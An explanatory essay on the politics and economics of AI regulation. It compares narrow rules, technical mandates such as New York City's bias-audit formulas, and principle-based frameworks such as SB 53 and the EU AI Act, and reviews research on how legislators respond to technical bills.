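# The politics of simple rules, technical mandates and broad frameworks in AI regulation

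## Kinds of AI rule and the path from proposal to law

AI regulation consists of the laws and official rules that govern how companies, public bodies and individuals develop and use artificial intelligence. It ranges from criminal bans on one kind of image to the European Union's AI Act, a single statute covering AI across the whole economy. In the United States, much of it comes from the states. According to *Mapping AI Policy*, a 2026 legal primer, state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, but enacted almost 150.

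The primer criticizes the press for grouping different kinds of AI rules together as "AI legislation". Colorado's AI Act of 2024 deals with discrimination by automated decision systems, while California's SB 53 of 2025 deals with catastrophic risks from the most powerful models. Journalists have described both as landmark AI laws, although the two have almost no subject matter in common. Similarly, people arguing about what form a law should take often use "narrow", "specific" and "simple" interchangeably.

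### Scope, specificity and technical complexity

The scope of a law is the range of harms, uses and actors it covers. A narrow law covers one harm, one use or one class of developer, and can be stated in one sentence.

Rules and principles differ in when their content is decided. The content of a rule, such as a speed limit, is set before anyone acts, while the content of a principle, such as a duty to drive safely, is worked out when someone applies it. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) apply this distinction to AI. A principle might require that advanced systems be "safe and secure", and a rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities by following a named protocol. They treat the two as ends of a spectrum, and say the right point on it can differ between requirements in the same law and change over time. American lawyers usually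 call a principle a "standard", which is easily confused with technical standards, the documents in which engineers and standards bodies set out agreed methods.

Technical complexity is the amount of specialist knowledge needed to understand what a law requires and to tell whether someone has complied. A rule can be specific without being complex. For example, a 48-hour deadline is as specific as a statistical test, but anyone can check whether it was met. A technical mandate, meaning a legal duty to carry out specified engineering or testing steps, is both specific and complex. A principle-based framework sets general duties and leaves companies, regulators or courts to decide what they require. It is easy to read, but deciding what "safe" means for a particular model still takes specialist knowledge.

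Four real measures occupy different positions.

| Measure | Scope | Specificity | Technical complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Narrow: intimate images published without consent | High | Low |
| New York City's bias-audit rule | Narrow: automated hiring and promotion tools | High | High |
| EU AI Act | Broad | Mixed: principles and detailed duties | High in places |
| UK cross-sector principles | Broad | Low | Low on paper |

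The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is authentic or a "digital forgery" made with AI or other software. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Online platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC, the federal consumer-protection agency that enforces the removal duty, summarises the whole law in three sentences.

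The idea is simple and easy for the public to understand, but the statute is less simple and runs to several pages. To convict someone for a forgery of an adult, a prosecutor must show that the person depicted did not consent, had not voluntarily exposed in public what the image depicts, and was harmed or was meant to be harmed. The image must also not be a matter of public concern. The forgery must look authentic to a reasonable person, so the law does not cover obvious fakes. The offence covers publishing an image or threatening to publish it, but not making one and keeping it.

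The amending regulation of July 2026, whose text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adds to the EU's AI Act a ban on systems that generate intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. For companies that put a system on the market, the ban applies if generating such images is the system's intended purpose. It also applies if the system can foreseeably and reproducibly generate them without significant technical modification, and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it. Whether safeguards are adequate can only be judged by looking at a particular system, so the ban is simple to state but relies partly on a broad principle. It applies from 2 December 2026, as Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) notes.

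New York City's rule on hiring software is equally narrow and much harder to read. Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless it has undergone a bias audit within the past year, as the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) explains. The department then had to specify what an audit is. Under the text in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) (AGORA is an online archive of AI laws), an independent auditor first works out a selection rate for each group:

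selection rate = applicants in the group whom the tool moves forward ÷ all applicants in the group

If 100 Hispanic women apply and 40 get an interview, their rate is 40 percent. The auditor then compares groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 40 percent of Hispanic women and 50 percent of the most selected group, the impact ratio for Hispanic women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. The auditor repeats this calculation for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for every combination of them, and may leave out a group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. If the tool gives scores instead of picking people, the auditor counts how many in each group score above the median of the whole sample. The rule also specifies when an audit may use invented test data instead of real hiring records. The employer must commission the calculation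 and publish it, but the rule sets no ratio below which the employer must stop using the tool.

A mandate of this kind can also cover a whole industry. China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025 sets requirements for training data, model safety and safety measures in generative AI services, and supports the official filing, testing and evaluation of those services. It took effect on 1 November 2025, according to *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a translation published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research group. In its introduction to the translation, CSET says it is unclear whether the stricter measures can be enforced, given the cutthroat competition among Chinese developers.

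The EU AI Act, which the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls "the world's first comprehensive AI law", has provisions at different points on each of these scales. Its requirement that companies support their staff's "AI literacy" is a principle, and under the amended text nobody has to guarantee any specific level of it. The Act also lists six conditions that must all be met when using sensitive personal data to correct bias in a high-risk system. The United Kingdom's cross-sector principles are just as broad and far shorter, consisting of a handful of headings such as safety, fairness and accountability, which existing regulators apply in their own fields.

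### FLOP, frontier developers and preemption

Laws on the most advanced AI often decide whom they cover by measuring computation. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one arithmetic step by a computer on numbers that it stores as a string of digits with an exponent, much as in scientific notation. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the AI Act's list of definitions, includes any "mathematical operation or assignment" on such numbers. Training a model takes an enormous quantity of these steps, and their total measures how much computing went into it. (The similar-looking FLOP/s, operations per second, measures the speed of a chip.)

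A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which legal duties apply. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. California's threshold, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is ten times higher at 10^26. It counts both integer and floating-point operations, and includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run.

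Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and each law has its own test for which companies qualify. Under SB 53, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the 10^26 threshold. A frontier developer is "large", and has additional duties, if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Only large ones must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the law leaves most of that framework's content to the company. SB 53 therefore uses a numerical threshold to define who is covered and something close to a principle to govern how large developers manage catastrophic risk.

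European law classifies the model instead of the company, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent. A developer whose largest model took 5 × 10^25 operations would fall under the European presumption but have no obligations under SB 53.

Under preemption, federal law displaces state law. Preemption can be total, or it can displace only state laws weaker than the federal one, which lawyers call floor preemption. In 2025 an early version of President Trump's budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The Stimson Center's *AI Regulation* recounts that many of its supporters saw the moratorium as a stopgap until Congress could pass a comprehensive federal law. States can also preempt local rules. SB 53 displaces those adopted since 1 January 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier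 developers manage catastrophic risk, according to the bill summary at Plural Policy (2025).

### Where a proposal can stop

To become law, a proposal must pass a series of veto points, the term political scientists use for stages where an identifiable person or body, such as a committee, a chamber or a governor, can stop it. Opponents need to win at only one of them. In a legislature with two chambers, a bill typically faces a committee and a floor vote in each, and then the governor or president. If it had an independent two-in-three chance at each of those five points, it would pass them all about 13 times in 100. Real chances are not independent, since sponsors write bills with the later stages in mind, but the calculation shows why quite popular ideas can fail.

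Before a proposal can become law, its subject has to reach the agenda, the short list of problems that lawmakers treat as needing action. The Stimson Center's analysis identifies an obstacle specific to AI. Some experts expect machines that match or exceed human intelligence and want policy to prepare for them, while others consider that prospect a distraction from present harms such as discrimination and job losses. Legislators, who are rarely experts themselves, struggle to decide which risks to take up. Congress did act on non-consensual intimate images, where there was no such split.

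Drafting turns an idea into legal text, and in technical fields the idea can turn out to have several conflicting meanings. *Mapping AI Policy* reports that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them mutually exclusive. Whoever drafts a law against biased algorithms must either pick one and defend it against people who prefer another, or use a phrase like "reasonable care", as Colorado's legislators did, and leave the choice to somebody else.

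In committee, a smaller group of legislators examines the bill, amends it, and sends it on or lets it die. Staff analyses often show what a sponsor has given up. Senator Scott Wiener sponsored California's SB 53 after his 2024 bill, SB 1047. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" and as taking a "very light-touch approach" built on transparency.

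In a floor vote, the whole chamber votes on the bill. Members can remove a provision at this stage without rejecting the rest of the bill. Congress dropped the moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill this way, after heavy criticism from advocates of states' rights and of AI ethics.

At the signature stage, one person can veto a bill, though a legislature with enough votes can override the veto. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after it had passed both chambers. He then convened a working group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. He signed SB 53, which drew on that report, on 29 September 2025. Virginia's governor also vetoed a bill similar to Colorado's after the legislature passed it. The EU has no equivalent stage. The Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, must agree on one text.

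After a law is enacted, an agency has to write detailed rules, companies have to comply, and courts may step in. New York City's department published two drafts of its bias-audit rule, held two hearings and twice postponed enforcement from the original date of 1 January 2023, according to the law blog Byte Back. The final rule also limits the law to tools whose output the employer relies on alone, weighs more than any other criterion, or uses to overrule other conclusions. An employer who gives the software's score the same weight as an interview, and does not use it to overrule other conclusions, needs no audit.

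Larger laws have also been delayed. Colorado enacted its AI Act in May 2024 and then postponed its requirements to June 2026 at the earliest. The EU moved the AI Act's main compliance dates to December 2027 and August 2028. According to ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026), it did so nine days before the first set of high-risk rules was due to apply. Narrow laws can also be stopped at this stage. Federal courts have blocked the election-deepfake laws of California and Hawaii because their wording could deter parody and satire, which the constitutional right to free speech protects.

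### Three questions about the politics of form

This section examines why technical mandates meet resistance, why simple rules attract support, and what determines the Overton window, the range of policies a politician can back without seeming extreme.

The first two questions each assume something that may be false. The Stimson Center's analysis holds that targeted policies "stand a better chance of passing" than comprehensive ones, and the record of Congress up to 2025 fits that. But this claim is about scope and does not show that legislators dislike technical detail. New York City's council, for example, passed a narrow law that led to a page of formulas. The TAKE IT DOWN Act by itself is also weak evidence that simplicity helps a bill pass, because almost everyone already agreed about the harm, and a more complicated law on the same subject might also have passed. Separating these explanations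 requires cases or experiments in which the complexity of a proposal changes while its subject and scope stay the same. It also requires data on failed bills, because enacted laws alone cannot show whether simple proposals pass more often or legislators just introduce more of them.

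## What rules and principles cost, and who bears the cost

Rules and principles impose costs at different times and on different people. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analysed these costs for law in general. A rule typically costs more to create, because whoever writes it has to study the problem and decide what the law will require before anyone acts. A principle (a "standard" in Kaplow's American usage) takes less work to write, but anyone deciding how to act has to work out what it requires, and so does the court or regulator that later judges what they did. That work recurs with every case, so which form is cheaper depends largely on how often people will have to apply the law.

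### The break-even point

In a simplified version of the argument, R and S are the costs of writing the rule and the principle, r and s are the costs of applying each once, and n is the number of applications.

total cost of the rule = R + r × n

total cost of the principle = S + s × n

As long as the principle costs more to apply than the rule (s is greater than r), the rule is cheaper when

n > (R − S) ÷ (s − r)

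Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rule costs 10 to write and 0.1 to apply each time, while the principle costs 1 to write and 0.4 to apply each time. They break even after (10 − 1) ÷ (0.4 − 0.1) = 30 applications, when each has cost 13 in total. The table compares three situations in which each company has one case a year. A deployer is a company that uses an AI system, often one that somebody else built.

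| Invented situation | Cases | Cost of rule | Cost of principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five developers, rule lasts six years | 30 | 13 | 13 |
| Five developers, rule outdated after two years | 10 | 11 | 5 |
| 1,000 deployers, first year | 1,000 | 110 | 401 |

A rule that covers five developers takes six years to break even, so it never does if it is out of date after two. If it covers 1,000 deployers, it breaks even in about eleven days. A rule that lasts two years needs more than 15 cases a year to be worth writing.

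Rules can go out of date quickly. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, cites the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a US law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it.

The result depends on what counts as a case. A case arises whenever somebody has to work out what the law requires, so prosecutions are only a small part of the total. If each of the five developers makes six release decisions a year, they reach 30 cases within one year, and even the rule with a two-year life is worth writing. The small number of frontier developers is therefore not enough on its own to justify choosing principles over rules.

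The formula also leaves out how well the law works. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to do what the law wants when they can find out cheaply what that is, which favours rules. A small employer can look up a deadline but may never pay a lawyer to find out what "reasonable care" means for its hiring software. Kaplow also separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. Simplicity causes some of the errors that critics often blame on rules, such as catching harmless conduct and missing harmful conduct. A detailed rule can make fine distinctions, and a court can apply a principle crudely.

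### Who pays

The government pays to write a rule. Under a principle, each company pays to interpret its own duties, and regulators and courts pay to judge disputes. In the example with 1,000 deployers, the principle saves the government 9 in drafting costs but adds 300 in application costs in the first year, much of which companies would pay. Legal advice is also a bigger burden for a small company than for a large one, because both often need an answer to the same question.

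Companies bear another risk under a principle, because a court decides what was reasonable after something has gone wrong. People who know that an accident happened tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was, so a developer that took sensible precautions may still lose. Companies can also take advantage of a principle. If a duty depends on what precautions are affordable, a developer can exaggerate its costs, because the regulator mostly does not know them. A fixed rule prevents this once it is in force, although companies can still exaggerate their costs while the government is writing it.

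### How precise a rule should be

Administrative lawyers divide a rule's precision into three qualities. A rule is transparent if its words have a settled meaning, accessible if people can apply it to a real situation without much effort, and congruent if following it produces the result its drafters wanted.

The retirement of airline pilots is a common illustration. A rule that pilots must stop flying at 60 is transparent and accessible, but it grounds some healthy pilots and lets some unfit younger ones keep flying. A ban on flying by anyone who poses an "unreasonable risk" states the aim exactly but gives pilots little idea of who is barred. A formula that combines the results of medical tests might come closer to the aim than the age limit and be more predictable than the ban, but it would be hard to use. The three correspond closely to a simple rule, a principle and a technical mandate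 in AI law. A compute threshold resembles the age limit, and New York City's impact ratio resembles the medical formula.

American administrative lawyers have tended to prefer precision. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, favours it in general. In 1970 it recommended that the Securities and Exchange Commission put its interpretations into rules as far as feasible, and by 1975 it had sent similar recommendations to agencies dealing with immigration, parole, labour certification and banking.

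Even a very precise rule can leave room for disagreement. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay 2023) cites a 2013 experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote software to enforce simple speed limits. Given the same driving data, the programs issued significantly different numbers and types of tickets. A speed limit does not specify, for example, whether a driver who stays above it for ten minutes has committed one offence or several. The programmers had to fill such gaps themselves, so applying a rule (r in the formula) always has some cost.

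### When principles fail

*Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) examines the political rhetoric around principles, mainly in financial regulation. Supporters call principles-based regulation flexible and good for innovation, while critics call it lax. The paper distinguishes four forms (formal, substantive, full and polycentric), so two people arguing about the approach may have different systems in mind. A rulebook can consist of principles while the regulator's staff still enforce it like a checklist.

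Black also describes seven paradoxes, which concern interpretation, communication, compliance, enforcement, internal management, ethics and trust. In compliance, for example, a paradox can arise when a principle leaves companies free to choose their own methods. A company that fears punishment may copy whatever the regulator last approved. Companies then behave alike despite their freedom, and the approved method works as an unwritten rule.

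Detailed rules do not necessarily avoid these problems. Black's solution is trust between regulators and companies, but the last paradox is that principles can help create trust, yet work only if a core of trust already exists. This is a serious problem for AI regulation, which many supporters want because they do not trust the developers.

Black (2010), in *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation*, reports that the reputation of principles-based regulation took "a severe battering" in the 2008 financial crisis and that detailed rules "did not fare much better". The crisis is therefore weak evidence for choosing either form, although it counts against relying on principles where oversight is poor.

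### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues apply this literature to frontier AI. They recommend that legislators begin with high-level duties, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent third parties should closely monitor how developers comply, and governments should urgently build the expertise to do this. As good practices emerge and regulators become more capable, the law should probably become more rule-based.

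The proposed oversight is demanding. A developer might have to submit a safety case before releasing a model, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Outside testers would look for dangerous capabilities and check whether the company had followed its own policies. Regulators would need the power to correct inadequate practices, and some might work permanently in the developers' offices. These requirements would apply only to frontier developers, with lighter treatment for the great majority of AI systems.

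Schuett and colleagues reach this conclusion by considering nine safety practices one at a time. Some duties could already be written as rules, for example by listing the information that developers must report about their models. For preventing misuse, they would have standards bodies set a goal, such as a level of resistance to "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), and leave the method open. Much of the work on making models refuse harmful requests had relied on training with human feedback, but newer research suggested that intervening on a model's internal representations might work better. A law that prescribed the older method could have locked it in. They would also keep the duty to audit training data general, because standards bodies may lack both the expertise and access to the data.

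The recommendations rest on seven assumptions:

1. Nobody yet understands the risks of frontier AI well, and the risks change quickly.
2. Many safety practices are still new, and tests for dangerous capabilities have no established best practice.
3. Developers are best placed to invent safety practices, because they employ many of the leading researchers and can give them unrestricted access to models.
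4. Developers' incentives do not match the public interest, since the market pushes them to spend too little on safety.
5. Regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information.
6. Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules for them.
7. Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty, because they are few and rich.

Events since 2024 have strengthened the assumption that AI's risks are poorly understood. Winter and Bullock note that by April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had identified thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, many of them critical. Releasing a similarly capable model to the public without warning would probably have been legal.

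The assumption about regulators' expertise also looks stronger, which weakens the case for the proposal. Winter and Bullock report that the US and the EU are struggling to fill critical AI posts, and that private pay can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude. Britain's AI Security Institute has roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, which Winter and Bullock still consider far too little. A proposed US rule would have given the government more information by requiring about five companies to report regularly on matters such as their safety tests, but it lapsed after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

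The claim that safety practices are too new for rules has weakened for documentation. California and New York now require developers to publish safety frameworks much like the ones they were already writing voluntarily, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further by asking for a detailed report on each model. Lawmakers can evidently specify which documents a company must produce, though they still cannot specify what evidence would prove a model safe.

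The evidence mostly supports Schuett and colleagues' view that developers are best placed to innovate. Engineers at some leading developers say that current AI systems write a significant majority of the code for the next ones, which concentrates knowledge inside those companies. Government institutes and independent groups such as METR and Apollo Research also test frontier models, but they depend on developers for access.

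Evidence about incentives is harder to interpret. The developers covered by the lapsed US reporting rule accepted its basic idea, and some leading companies have asked for mandatory audits. But filing a few reports a year was a small burden, so their support doesn't show how they would behave if safety required a long delay. Schuett and colleagues concede that poor incentives do not clearly favour either rules or principles. A company that cannot be trusted to interpret a principle may also follow the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose.

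DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, weakens the assumption that frontier developers are few and rich. It apparently spent less than six million dollars on the final training run of the base model behind R1, the system it released in January 2025. That figure excludes earlier research and failed runs, but it suggests that a company could reach the frontier without a legal department like Google's.

The most fragile assumption is that regulators can judge a safety case they could not have written themselves. Assessing one may well be easier than writing it, but it still takes specialists, and governments are failing to hire them. If no regulator can assess compliance with a principle, the developer in effect decides whether it has complied. Rules do not automatically solve this, because an agency without experts will write bad technical rules too. Such an agency can still enforce rules that need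 little expertise to check, such as a reporting deadline or a duty to publish a document.

Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that rules might be preferable if adequate safety measures already existed and policymakers could write them down, if others could innovate as well as the developers, and if legal certainty were a main goal. They also mention that American nuclear regulation largely went the other way, beginning with concrete rules and moving towards principles later. But there the regulator had in-house experts to write the rules.

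### When the quarrel takes place

The political fight over a law comes when someone has to bear the cost of working out what it requires. Suppose a bill banned any hiring tool that selects one group at less than 80 percent of the rate of another. Vendors could test their products against that threshold before the vote and lobby accordingly, and civil-rights groups that wanted 90 percent could lobby too. If the bill instead required "reasonable care", both sides could support it, each expecting regulators or courts to interpret the phrase in its favor. New York City's council took a middle course by leaving the definition of a bias audit to a city department, so much of the argument over the definition came after the council voted.

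Postponing the dispute helps a bill pass, but it moves the decision to places that voters watch less and where companies with good lawyers have an advantage. It also hides the cost. A legislature that chooses a principle for 1,000 deployers avoids expensive drafting and a fight over numbers, but companies and courts bear the larger cost later, when few people will connect it with the vote.

The more efficient approach can therefore have less electoral appeal. Detailed rules save the most money when a law covers thousands of deployers, but they also give the most companies a definite reason to object. Principles make most economic sense for a handful of frontier developers in a fast-changing field, yet a politician can explain a ban or a numerical threshold to voters far more easily than a duty to manage risk acceptably.

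California's vetoed SB 1047 illustrates the second conflict. Earlier versions let a regulator update the definition of covered models. The final bill added a fixed condition, that a model cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock think this was probably meant to assure start-ups that the bill would affect only very large businesses. They argue that DeepSeek's cheap training run would have made the figure more or less obsolete within months, and changing it would have taken a new bill. If they are right about the motive, the sponsors accepted a less durable law to give start-ups an assurance that everyone could understand.

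### Laws that mix both

Real laws rarely consist only of rules or only of principles, but the cost model's break-even calculation still works if legislators apply it to each requirement instead of the whole law. SB 53, for example, combines numerical thresholds with safety frameworks that companies write themselves. This mix is sensible on Kaplow's logic, because every company near a threshold has to work out whether the law covers it, while only a few have to work out how to manage a catastrophic risk.

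Principles also turn into rules as courts and regulators publish decisions. In the invented example, suppose that k cases settle the principle's meaning, so that each further case costs 0.1, the same as under the rule. The principle's extra cost of application then stops growing at 0.3 × k, and the principle always stays cheaper than the rule if k is below 30. Starting with a principle is therefore more attractive than the simple formula implies, provided that courts and regulators decide cases and publish the decisions. If disputes end in private settlements, no public decisions accumulate and every company continues to bear the full cost of applying the principle.

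### Building capacity before regulating

Winter and Bullock would put off most of the choice. They argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend very large sums on becoming able to regulate well later, a strategy they call "radical optionality". They think AI may bring a change at least as great as the industrial revolution within ten years, and that nobody knows what such systems will do or how best to govern them. They also argue that a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight, and that the necessary institutions take years to build.

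The measures Winter and Bullock favour include reporting duties, whistleblower protection, government testing of models, security standards and much better pay for government experts. Audits of companies' safety policies would follow once the reporting duties were in place. For later obligations they prefer flexible forms, such as "if-then" commitments that apply only after a defined trigger. They would mostly collect information first, whereas Schuett and colleagues would impose a general safety duty on developers at once. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost of Winter and Bullock's measures. A capable agency lowers the cost of writing and applying both rules and principles, so the money is useful whichever one a legislature eventually picks.

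People who want strict rules now object that waiting could allow irreversible harm. Winter and Bullock reply that governments have a poor record of predicting technology and that early rules are hard to undo. They also argue that sweeping measures such as a treaty against frontier development have no realistic chance of passing soon, so even people who favour them should support capacity-building in the meantime.

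Opponents of regulation worry that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that elected politicians should oversee the agency, and they leave expanded emergency powers out of their plan because of the danger of government abuse. They cite the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they believe the government was misusing powers meant for use against foreign adversaries and in wartime emergencies to punish a domestic company for its position in a contract negotiation. They also point out that the leading proposals for private regulators still need a competent public office to license and supervise those regulators.

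Their argument about money is less convincing. They hold that a measure is worth paying for even if it has a 95 percent chance of being wasted, as long as it might improve the outcome of such a large transition. That reasoning would justify almost any expense, and it doesn't help an agency decide which experts or tests to pay for first.

The plan also faces a political problem. An agency can prepare options, but a legislature will often have to act before anyone can use them, and Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Capacity-building faces the same problem. Almost everyone says in public that governments should invest more in testing AI models, but people in Washington have treated the bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal to create a federal evaluation programme as a messaging bill, with no serious chance of enactment.

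## Why legislators resist complex technical mandates

Legislators vote on far more bills than they have time to study. In Grossmann's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), the political scientist Christian Fong recalls reading some of the bills before Congress and trying to decide how he would vote. He couldn't make sense of about three-quarters of them, even though he knew his own opinions and had no election to worry about. Technical mandates make the problem worse. Most people can form a view on a ban on forged intimate images after a quick summary, but to judge a required test for AI models, a legislator would also need to know whether the test detects the danger, what it costs and how soon it will be out of date.

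The usual explanation for resistance to technical mandates is that legislators lack the time and knowledge to assess them, and fear blame if one goes wrong. But legislators who dislike what a mandate would do can also call it too complex, which sounds more reasonable than objecting to its goal. Both groups would likely vote against the bill, but better briefings would mainly help those who don't understand it.

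### Getting legislators' attention

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff tested what gets state legislators to engage with AI policy (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, 2023). Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 legislative offices and randomly varied the message. Some offices received a story, others received expert information with fact sheets, and a control group received only background on the think tank. The emails also presented AI as a matter of either economic and international competition or ethics. One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Every email invited the legislator to a webinar.

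Stories raised engagement by 34 percent over the control group, and expert information by 28 percent. Schiff and Schiff conclude that the two worked equally well. The ethical and economic versions also worked equally well.

The study measured engagement by counting clicks on links and webinar registrations and attendance. Random assignment of the emails makes it fairly likely that their content caused the difference. But a click shows only that someone in the office was curious enough to look, not that the legislator understood the material, changed their mind or would vote for anything. The percentages are relative increases. If 5 in every 100 control offices had engaged (an invented figure), a 34 percent increase would bring that to 6.7.

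Attention can even hurt a proposal. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that stories could reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies. In the AI experiment, expert information drew more interest from legislators than a plain introduction, which is evidence against the idea that technical material puts them off. However, a fact sheet is much easier to read than a statutory testing protocol.

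Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more with the emails. Some state legislatures meet for only about a month a year, so the legislatures with the least in-house expertise are also the hardest for outside experts to reach. Offices in states that had not yet passed an AI law were more responsive, which suggests that many wanted help.

Whether to hire more experts is a partisan question among legislators. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed state legislators between late 2021 and early 2022. Republicans were about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support increasing the government's capacity and expertise in AI. Only 129 offices in 44 states responded, about 2 percent of those invited. None were in California, whose legislature later produced the best-known frontier AI bills. The sample was fairly representative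 of state legislators, with somewhat too many Republicans, but it is too small for precise estimates.

Data on which states pass AI laws cannot separate the effect of expertise from that of ideology either. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) finds that younger, wealthier, Democratic-leaning states lead on AI legislation. Wealthier states can presumably afford more legislative staff, but Democrats are also more willing to regulate.

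### Briefings and trusted colleagues

Zelizer's experiments come closer to measuring support. He worked as an unpaid intern for the veterans' caucus in a southern state legislature and prepared briefings on 16 real bills. He briefed each of about 75 legislators on four randomly chosen bills, using a one-page report and about 15 minutes of discussion. He could then compare support for the bills he had explained with support for those he had not.

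In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information*, Zelizer (2018) reports that briefing legislators on bills increased cosponsorship, which is public support for a bill before any vote, by 60 percent over the baseline. The absolute effect was modest, about one extra cosponsor for every 20 legislators briefed. He criticized one bill for a drafting flaw, and legislators who heard about the flaw were less likely to cosponsor or vote for the bill. This suggests that the information itself mattered, not just the attention from an intern.

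But the briefings also widened disagreement, because they persuaded only legislators who were already inclined to support a bill. If AI bills work the same way, explaining a technical mandate will win over sympathetic legislators who were unsure of it, but few of its opponents.

Legislators also learn from each other. In this legislature they shared offices in pairs, so when Zelizer repeated the experiment in 2016, he checked whether briefing one legislator also affected the office mate. Combining both years, he found the effect on the office mate was about 60 percent as large as the effect on the briefed legislator. An outside advocate gave some of the 2016 briefings, and those had no measurable effect. This may be because legislators discount people who want something from them, but Zelizer did not observe those meetings and warns against reading much into the result.

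Fong found similar behaviour in Congress by studying members who joined a committee mid-session, when little else had changed, and colleagues who had often cosponsored their bills. Those colleagues voted with the new committee member about four more times over the session. That is a small increase among hundreds of votes, but they already agreed 73 percent of the time, which left little disagreement to resolve. Adding up these effects across all committees, Fong estimates that cues from colleagues decide between 5 and 30 percent of roll-call votes. The effect was larger between members of different parties than between members of the same party.

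A complex AI bill may pass if a few trusted members understand it and vouch for it, because most of their colleagues rely on their judgment and don't need to learn how a model evaluation works. The bill can fail for the same reason if a trusted member has doubts.

Both researchers expect weaker effects on issues that voters care about. Zelizer's bills concerned veterans, a popular and mostly nonpartisan cause. In experiments he cites for comparison, voters contacted their legislators about a bill, which raised support by 10 to 15 percentage points, two to three times the effect of his briefings. AI was a fairly obscure subject for state legislators in 2021, but by 2026 it had become an election issue, so a neutral briefing would probably change fewer minds now.

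### Which department and which committee

A technical mandate needs an agency to run it. When the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, promoted its model bill on AI safety, one of the most common questions was which Cabinet department should run the proposed new office. Its staff had to study the organisation charts of the Departments of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security. They learned that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, does not regulate and did not want to host enforcement. They eventually decided that Commerce would need a new regulatory office, which Senator Mitt Romney also proposed in December 2024. This is one group's recollection, but the question was administrative, and a simpler safety test would not have answered it.

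Congressional committees divide up subjects, so a bill that covers many subjects goes to many committees. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It covers audits of frontier developers, protection for whistleblowers, school lessons, job forecasts, financial crime and liquid cooling for computers.

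If Obernolte and Trahan had introduced their draft as one bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Even if each committee independently had a 90 percent chance of finishing in time, all eight would do so only about 43 percent of the time. Obernolte and Trahan avoided this by splitting the draft into 11 bills and sending each to the committee responsible for its subject.

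Saxena writes that the House Science Committee cleared 11 bills in July and that the frontier safety bill was separate. The committee's record lists ten AI bills, which the committee approved on 25 June. At least six of the ten cover the same subjects as sections of the draft. The table lists all ten and the FRONTIER Act, which is the frontier safety bill.

| Bill | What it would do | Committee vote |
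|---|---|---|
| AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act | Voluntary guidelines for preparing federal data for AI training | 29–0 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Put the federal AI testing centre into law | 29–0 |
| CREATE AI Act | Give researchers access to computing power and data | 29–0 |
| NSF AI Education Act | Fund scholarships and training | 33–0 |
| LIFT AI Act | Fund AI literacy in schools | 34–1 |
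| READ AI Models Act | Pilot voluntary templates for documenting models | 35–0 |
| Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act | Support standards for tracing the origin of digital content | 35–0 |
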